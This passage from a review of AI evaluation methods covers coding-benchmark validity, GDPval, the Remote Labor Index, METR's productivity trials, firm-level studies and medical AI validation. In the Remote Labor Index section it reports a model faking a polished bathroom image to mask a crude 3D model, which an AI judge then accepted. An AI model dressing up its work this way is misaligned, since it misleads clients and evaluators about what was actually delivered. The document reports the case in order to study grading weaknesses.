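The difference looks even larger when METR expresses it as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are rough because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks.

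There is much less evidence about whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, but the standard error was 5.5, so the 95% interval includes zero. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the acceptance rate rose faster than the pass rate.

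METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the much stronger models of late 2026.

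### When the tests reject good work

The tests in METR's sample erred mostly by passing patches that maintainers would refuse. Tests can also reject correct patches, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and five software engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent-assisted review put the number of broken tasks at 200 (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers put it at 249 (34.1%).

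Many of the faults come from reusing material that developers wrote for one another. A project's tests check the particular change its developers made, so a different but correct solution can fail them, though a human reviewer could read it and accept it. The engineers found tests that checked too little in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found them in 4.1%, so the balance between tests that are too strict and tests that are too lenient is also uncertain.

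The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound, at least 7 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that the tests were too weak to catch, and others may be correct guesses at unstated requirements. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

### GDPval: blind comparison with a professional

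Most paid work can't be checked by running tests, so researchers have to ask people to judge it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2026), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 highly paid, mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Its 1,320 tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average and end in a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, document or presentation.

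According to the research group Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled deliverables, one from the model and one from a professional, and ranks them. The model wins, ties or loses. This design has a human baseline built in, because a model exactly as good as the professionals should win as often as it loses, however much the graders disagree. Noise in the grading pulls every score towards an even split, so a weak model looks better than it is and a strong model's lead looks smaller.

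When OpenAI announced GDPval in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47% of comparisons on 220 tasks and GPT-5 38.8%, according to CoinGeek. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines that result alongside sample tasks. It is important to check how such figures treat ties, because a model with 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses scores 40% if only wins count and 70% if ties count too.

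The results also varied by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.1 a win rate of 14% on plain text and 45% to 48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. The plain-text tasks may have been harder for it, or graders may have given credit for attractive formatting. These figures can't separate the two explanations.

For newer models, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* uses Elo ratings, a chess system that rates players by their results against each other. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is third with 1856. Under the usual Elo formula, a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of direct comparisons. The ratings don't measure what share of the work a client would accept.

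### The Remote Labor Index: commissioned projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests acceptance more directly, using projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. It collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and kept 240 that were complete and of professional quality. Each includes the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's finished work, and the time and price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Many involve 3D models, animation, architecture or audio.

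Three evaluators each judge whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators, but when almost every project fails, evaluators would usually agree even by chance. Two evaluators who each approved a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time. High agreement will be harder to reach as models improve and more of their work is borderline.

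When the index launched, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. In 2026, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the newest scores, which are 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) dates these scores to 9 November 2026.

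Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals for these rates. A simple calculation from the 240 projects puts Fable 5.2's rate between about 35% and 48%, far above the earlier models' rates. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by one project.

Better models probably don't explain the whole rise. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By the time of the Fable 5 test, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 itself, and agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticised the work, and the first revised it in response. A business would use such help too, so the newer scores are fair estimates of what the whole system can do, but they don't measure how much the models alone improved.

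Human grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI agent that opened and inspected the files. The center tuned this judge to match the human acceptance rate for earlier models, then used it on two new ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and the humans 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. To catch this, a grader has to open the 3D file and look at it, which AI agents still did unreliably. The judge did rank the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Statisticians can correct scores like these using a small human-graded sample.

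### One model, two very different scores

GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval and, in its best run, 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The two benchmarks use very different work, and many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require animation or 3D software that agents of that period handled badly. Project length alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the projects that had taken freelancers longer.

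The grading differs too. GDPval's experts don't know which deliverable came from the AI, while the Remote Labor Index gives evaluators the human work as the standard to meet, so any prejudice against AI could lower the AI's score on the index. The index also lacks the kind of baseline that METR used, because nobody has reported how a second freelancer's work on the same project would be judged against the first's. An equally skilled freelancer would sometimes fall short, perhaps often. Fable 5.2's 41.3% may therefore be closer to human performance than it looks, and hiring a second freelancer for even 50 of the projects would show roughly how much closer.

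Both tests also give the model a well-defined job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on these tests to accompany real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves dealing with the client, such as tutoring, but finding out what the client wants is a large part of many jobs.

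Epoch AI tried to get closer to ordinary employment by testing models on its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round with six models and 11 tasks. Epoch applied the standards it expects of its staff, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on its scoring rubric. In a later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the employee standard. An employer who needs all the important requirements met will evidently not accept work that meets two-thirds of the total. But Epoch is one small research organisation that tested a handful of tasks, and other employers may be easier to satisfy.

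### What acceptance leaves out

Reviewers judge work on the day they receive it, but Xia and Miller found a higher rate of bug fixes in AI-written code that projects had already accepted. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need long-term evaluation, such as improving a website's position in search results. This makes grading practical, but it removes projects in which the client is paying for a later result.

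Acceptance is also a poor measure of the time spent getting acceptable work. The index's measure of cost savings counts a failed project as saving nothing, but a client who inspects bad work and sends it back has lost time. Writing instructions and checking drafts also take time, and METR has measured developers' working time in separate trials.

Even good, cheap work may not be worth much. One project in the index is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Evaluators can judge whether a reasonable client would accept an AI-made version, and the records show what the freelancer charged for the original. But the company wanted more customers, and testing whether the AI's advertisement brings in as many as the freelancer's would require showing both to the public and counting the calls.

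## Does access to AI improve people's work in randomized trials?

Access to AI sometimes improves people's work, but the results have changed as the tools have changed, and the newest trials are the hardest to interpret. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR repeated the experiment later that year, and the results leaned towards a speed-up, but so many programmers were unwilling to work without AI that METR does not trust the figures. Researchers have since tried comparing one model with another and studying the records of whole firms.

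### The same task with and without AI

The effect of AI on how long a task takes is the difference between the time it would take with AI and the time it would take without. Nobody can observe both times, because a programmer who has fixed a bug can't fix it again as if for the first time. Comparing the tasks people chose to do with AI to those they chose to do alone doesn't isolate the effect, because the two groups of tasks may differ in other ways, such as difficulty.

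Randomization solves it for averages. If a coin toss decides which tasks may involve AI, the average time in the AI group estimates how long all the tasks would have taken with AI, and the average in the other group estimates how long they would all have taken without it. METR's researchers Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, define the effect as

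S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

An S of −50% means tasks take half as long with AI, and an S of +100% means they take twice as long. Other researchers report the same effect as a speed multiple, 1/(1 + S), so an S of −50% is a 2x speed-up.

The formula compares tasks on which people may use AI with tasks on which they may not, whether or not they actually use it. In METR's trial, programmers who were allowed to use AI did not use it on about 16% of the tasks for which the researchers had labelled screen recordings. Counting these tasks in the AI group is correct, because dropping them would let the programmers' own choices about when AI is worth using affect the comparison.

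### Task, person or firm

Researchers can randomize access to AI by task, person or firm, and the choice changes which effects they can detect. Randomizing by task requires the fewest people, since a few can supply hundreds of comparisons. Each programmer works both with and without AI, so a fast programmer speeds up both averages. But AI may change which tasks people take on, or let them run several at once, and a comparison of single tasks misses most of that.

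Randomizing people, as many clinical trials do, captures these changes because each person works with or without AI throughout, but it needs far more participants. With 16 programmers split into two groups of eight, one unusually quick person could noticeably shift the result. Randomizing firms would also capture effects on colleagues, such as having more code to check, but few researchers could persuade hundreds of companies to let their software be chosen at random.

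A speed-up on tasks is usually larger than the resulting gain in a person's output, because people also do work that AI has not sped up. METR (2026) models this for AI researchers with a standard formula from economics:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

U is the researcher's overall gain, β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, g is the speed-up in coding, and σ is how easily extra code can substitute for other work. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and AI doubles her coding speed. If extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work (σ = 0), she produces 1.33 times as much. If code is a fairly good substitute for other work (σ = 2), she produces 1.5 times as much. With σ at 0, even infinitely fast coding would only double her output. METR does not know the true value of σ for AI research, so it tries a range.

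### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, each meant to take no more than two hours, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. METR paid them $150 an hour and asked them to record their screens.

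Defining the tasks before randomization prevents a problem that affected earlier field experiments, which counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (proposed changes to a project). AI can raise all of these counts without anyone getting more done, for example if it writes longer code or if people split one change into three. In METR's trial, programmers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work when they could use AI. A study that only counted lines might have reported a large productivity gain.

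The programmers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw difference was 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted for the tasks in the AI group happening to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' estimates from before the coin toss. The interval is wide and only just excludes zero, so the trial is fairly good evidence of some slowdown but poor evidence about its size.

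The programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the programmers expected too much of AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. They warned that they had too little data to be confident about any one of them. Most of the explanations would matter less to someone starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues thought AI might well speed such people up.

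### Self-reported and measured speed

Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by about 19%. The 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts whom the researchers asked were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, so they knew roughly which tasks would be long. But they misjudged the difference AI made. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may partly explain the error, since easier work can feel faster. The lower effort may also be a good reason to use AI even if the work takes longer.

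More recent self-reports are much higher. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of respondents' work, because AI may encourage people to do things that are quick but unimportant. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building a dashboard that would once have taken a week, even though they hardly need it. The median estimates of the value of respondents' work were 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on how METR phrased the question.

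Subtracting 39 points to correct these answers would be a mistake, because METR knows of only one study that both measured people's speed and asked them about it. That study, METR's own 2025 trial, had 16 participants using much weaker tools. But there are other reasons to doubt the highest answers. Of the seven respondents who gave at least two estimates of 10 times or more, two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they were more realistic or because they gave that trial too much weight. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey may also overrepresent people with strong views about AI.

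### How the follow-up broke down

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 but otherwise kept the design much the same (METR, 2026).

The estimated change in task time was −18% for the returning programmers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). These estimates suggest that AI made the returning programmers about 1.2 times as fast and the new ones about 1.04 times as fast, but both intervals include no effect and a modest slowdown.

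The estimate moved from about a fifth slower with AI in the first trial to about a fifth faster for the returning programmers, although the comparison isn't exact because six of the original 16 did not return. The plus and minus signs are easy to misread, partly because METR's announcement describes the new result as "a speedup of −18%", which sounds like a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the returning programmers' result as essentially unchanged from the first trial, which would be true if the new figure were +18%.

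METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably made this worse, since it gave programmers less reason to do tedious work by hand.

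An invented example shows how much withheld tasks can affect a trial's result. A programmer has ten tasks. Six are small fixes that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and four are long, repetitive jobs that each take 5 hours by hand and 1 hour with AI. The table gives the total time for the tasks she submits to the trial.

| Tasks she submits | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change in time |
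|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 32 | 16 | −50% |
| Six small fixes and two long jobs | 22 | 14 | −36% |
| Six small fixes only | 12 | 12 | 0% |

The coin toss is fair in every row. If she submits only the small fixes, the trial correctly estimates that AI makes no difference to small fixes, but it doesn't estimate AI's effect on her work as a whole. Recruiting a thousand programmers who behave like her would only produce a very narrow confidence interval around zero.

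Dropping tasks after the coin toss causes a different bias, because the two groups no longer contain similar work. Suppose she submits all ten kinds of task but abandons any long task she is assigned to do without AI. The tasks she finishes without AI are all small fixes averaging 2 hours, while those she finishes with AI average 1.6 hours. AI appears to reduce the time by 20%, although the true reduction is 50%. Some of METR's participants behaved this way, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

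The argument that withholding hides a speed-up assumes that people withhold the tasks on which AI would save the most time. That assumption may not hold, since the programmers in the first trial badly misjudged AI's effect. A blogger writing as TFD (2026) checked it against METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This is some support for METR's view, but TFD gave no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference.

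TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and programmers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This gave a speed-up of about 20%, which TFD offers as a rough illustration, not a best guess. The real figure could be even larger, because data on submitted tasks don't measure how much AI would have helped with the 20-hour jobs that nobody submitted.

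METR had trouble measuring time as well. Some programmers started an agent on one task and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not easily say how long either task had taken. Others wrote more tests or documentation when they could use AI, so their tasks with and without AI did not produce the same work. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence about the size of any speed-up. From talking to participants, however, it believed that AI was helping them more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

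### Comparing two models on a fixed task

METR listed several possible solutions to these problems, including shorter experiments with higher pay and randomizing people instead of tasks. Randomizing people would remove the temptation to withhold particular tasks, but someone who dislikes doing half of their work without AI is unlikely to agree to do all of it without AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reports a pilot of a trial design in which everyone has AI. The pilot randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times, or a 45% cut in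 time.

This design avoids both kinds of withholding. Participants can't withhold their favourite tasks because METR chooses the task, and nobody has to work without AI. The design also counts only active human time, which suits agents that work for long periods on their own.

The result is an estimate of how much faster people make progress on this script with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6. It can help someone who already has Opus 4.6 decide whether to upgrade, but it doesn't show whether either model is better than none. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be alone, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.8 times their unaided speed, Fable 5 would make them only 1.44 times as fast. To estimate the total effect of AI from a comparison between models, researchers also need at least one trial that includes people working without AI, and people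 no longer want to join such trials.

The speed-up of 1.8 times also depends on the task. Optimizing a program usually brings large gains early and small ones later. Suppose Opus 4.6 users cut the running time from 60 minutes to 20 in their first 4.4 hours, then spent the rest of the day getting it down to 19. If users of another model reached 19 minutes in 4.4 hours, the speed-up would still be 1.8 times, even though their program was only one minute faster at that point. The speed-up might be much smaller earlier in the work, and it could be very different on a task such as designing a user interface. Because the pilot used only one task, it mainly shows that the method can work.

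### Whole firms and the queue for review

Even an accurate figure for individuals would not show whether their employers produce more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied this using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records cover 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and include code changes, calendar events, and progress on "issues", the items of work that teams assign and close.

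The firms were not randomly assigned to adopt AI, so Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in firms that adopted AI with the change over the same period in firms that had not. Suppose a firm closes 100 issues a month before adopting AI and 125 after, while a similar firm without AI goes from 100 to 115. The second firm's growth suggests that the first would have closed 15 more issues a month even without AI, so the estimated effect of AI is the remaining 10. This calculation removes the effects of permanent differences between the firms and of changes that affect all firms equally.

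The design is "staggered" because the firms in the data adopted AI at different times. A firm that adopted in June can serve as a comparison for one that adopted in January, but only until June. The design assumes that earlier adopters, later adopters and non-adopters would have followed similar trends without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended heavily on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took, which plausibly has little to do with how fast the firms were growing. The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy AI tools just as they began a big push to release more software, because the estimated effect of AI would then include the effect of the push.

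After firms adopted AI agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code, saved 20% more changes and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of issues closed rose only slightly, which was not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that issues had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain.

They traced the shortfall to code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. As in METR's formula for researchers, the gain is limited by the work that AI has not sped up, which here is review. *Vibe Coding* describes a similar pattern in data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Their review times and bugs grew several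 times faster than individual output.

The gap between 30% and 12% probably overstates how much productivity the firms lost in the queue. Lines of code are a poor measure of work, as METR's first trial showed, so some of the 30% may not have been a real gain. These estimates also can't exclude a 10% increase in issues closed by the same engineers, which would be valuable to a firm. Chen and Stratton also measured the effect of a firm adopting AI, which averages over engineers who used it constantly and those who never used it.

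### A model withdrawn for 19 days

A US export control directive unintentionally allowed a direct comparison of two recent models in ordinary use. It cut off all access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after the model became available, until 1 July. Most Fable 5 users moved to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed the public pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension, and compared them with those of 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

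Hua also used difference-in-differences, accounting for each developer's usual merge rate and for anything that affected everyone on a given day. Because the model became unavailable and then came back, the developers' results should have dropped and then recovered if the model helped. The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua found no improvement after five other model upgrades in 2026 either, with an average change of −0.9 points and an interval from −1.9 to +0.2.

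METR's speed-up of 1.8 times is for a very different outcome, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with it. People who later used Fable 5 were already getting 93% of their pull requests merged before it appeared, so no model could have raised the rate by more than about 7 points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who wrote the code had merged it in 95% of cases, and nobody else had approved it in 90%. A developer's decision to merge her own code probably depends more on her habits than on the model she uses.

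The number of merged pull requests is a somewhat better measure of how much people finished. Developers who switched to a newer model merged 2.4% more per week than those who didn't switch, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. Upgrades are therefore unlikely to have nearly doubled the number of changes people completed. They may still have made each change quicker, with developers using the time saved to work on harder problems or stop earlier. Hua's title is therefore stronger than the evidence, which doesn't measure the difficulty of pull requests or the hours developers worked.

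### Are trials out of date by the time they appear?

The most common objection to trials of AI is that the models change faster than researchers can publish. METR finished collecting data for its first trial in June 2025 and published in July, which is very fast for social science. The trial was still out of date within months, as programmers moved from assistants inside an editor to agents that carry out whole tasks. Anthropic had already released Fable 5.2 when METR published its pilot with Fable 5. A company choosing a coding tool in December 2026 should give almost no weight to the 19% slowdown from the first trial.

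Becker and colleagues partly accept this objection. They wrote in the original paper that their results did not imply that future models would fail to help, even in the same setting. Some of their other findings may hold for longer than the estimate, including how badly people judged AI's effect on their own speed. Nobody has shown that people judge it any better now, so a company that relies on a staff survey to decide whether its AI tools save time risks being misled by the same misjudgment.

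An old trial can also serve as a baseline for later ones. The change from +19% to −18% among METR's returning programmers is informative, despite its flaws, because the two trials used nearly the same method. Without repeated trials, it is hard to separate progress in AI from differences between methods. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, so the surveys may report larger gains partly because respondents had better tools.

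However, as AI improves, repeating a trial with people working unaided gets more expensive relative to work done with AI. One programmer expected to finish a job in 2 hours with AI and 20 without. At $150 an hour, METR would pay $300 for the job with AI and $3,000 without. If the next model cut the time with AI to half an hour, the unaided job would still cost $3,000, and the programmer would be even less willing to do it.

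Findings about organisations may stay accurate for longer than findings about models. If code review was already slowing down the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, a model that writes code twice as fast will lengthen the queue for review unless the firms change how they review. They may well do so, for instance by letting AI check routine changes, and that change would then make the estimate out of date.

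Companies can avoid much of the delay by running their own trials. A firm that plans to give a new assistant to 40 teams over two months could choose the order by lottery. Teams still waiting would keep their current assistant and serve as the comparison group, so nobody would have to work without AI. Because the order would be random, the firm would not need the assumption Chen and Stratton made about why some firms adopted earlier than others. The trial would cover only the firm's own engineers, and two months is too short to see most defects, but the firm would have results on the current model in time to use them.

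## What has medicine learned from testing AI on patients' outcomes?

Medical researchers have learned that a model's accuracy on past records poorly predicts its accuracy in another hospital, and that even an accurate model may not make patients measurably healthier. Full testing has four steps. Researchers measure the model's accuracy on past records, repeat the test on patients from other places or times (external validation), run the model on current patients without showing clinicians its predictions (silent running), and then conduct a randomized trial. The later steps generally cost more and come closer to measuring patients' outcomes.

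### Accuracy on past records

Most medical prediction models give each patient a risk score. Researchers usually summarise the scores' accuracy with the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

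A hospital that wants alerts from a model has to choose the score that triggers them. Three other numbers then describe how accurate the alerts are. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

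Testing a model on past patient records is quick because the outcomes have already happened. But the records contain what clinicians noticed, did and billed for, and a model can score well by predicting those things instead of the illness.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, released a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

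*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and reported an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. It flagged 17% of the patients without sepsis, and only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

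Clinicians had already recognised many of the cases the model caught. Only 183 of the patients it flagged, or about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. This number is a better guide to the model's value than the AUC, because a hospital gains little from an alert about a patient its doctors are already treating.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons why Epic's figure was higher. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Antibiotics were one of its inputs, so a doctor's suspicion of sepsis could raise the score. The Michigan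 researchers used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic and Michigan were estimating different quantities, and Michigan's was closer to what a hospital wants to know. The Michigan study can't separate the effect of changing the definition from that of changing the hospital. Both probably matter, since *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations of the model elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) measured a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two emergency departments.

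### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same health systems. This time the external results roughly matched Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

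Most alerts were still false because sepsis is rare. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. At the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland, about 18 in every 1,000 patients in the analysis had sepsis. The model flagged about 11 of them, but it also flagged 4% of the other 982 patients, which is another 39 people. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get far too many alerts.

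The 60% figure leaves out some of the hardest cases because the researchers followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of cases there. The alerts were also live during the study, so if one led to treatment that prevented sepsis, it was counted as a false alarm.

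By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one. These validations measured how well the models predicted sepsis, not whether using them reduced deaths.

### Silent running

In silent running, a model makes predictions about patients as they arrive, but the clinicians treating them can't see the predictions. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. Because the model can't influence treatment, it can't change the outcomes it predicts, and its mistakes can't harm anyone.

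In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model at a children's hospital in Toronto. They had built it to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, which they had kept out of training. When they ran it silently on 523 new kidney scans, the AUC fell to 0.50 and the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

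The new patients were younger, and more of their affected kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs before running the model raised the AUC to about 0.85. Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model and ran it silently on another 711 scans, where the AUC was 0.91. The 0.91 is more convincing than the 0.85, because they had found the fix by experimenting on the images that produced the 0.85.

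The original test could not have revealed the fault because its images came from the same collection as the training images. A randomized trial might have revealed it, but only after surgeons had seen useless predictions about real children.

The Toronto model also shared a weakness with Epic's. It was trained on whether each child eventually had surgery, so it learned to predict surgeons' decisions. If surgeons operate on some children unnecessarily, a model that predicts their decisions perfectly would recommend the same unnecessary operations.

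Silent running is also less standardised than trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found huge variation in how researchers do it. Even when researchers do it well, they can't learn whether clinicians would have believed the predictions or acted on them.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, counted 86 trials, of which 70 reported success on their main measure. That measure was usually a surrogate endpoint (a proxy), such as the number of tumours found instead of the number of deaths. Trials that use surrogates can be shorter and smaller, but a tool can improve a surrogate without helping patients.

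A large Swedish trial of breast screening measured both a common surrogate for patients' outcomes and a measure closer to those outcomes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

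| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises the earlier analysis of the trial that produced the detection rates. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), with no increase in false alarms.

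### Detection and cancers between screenings

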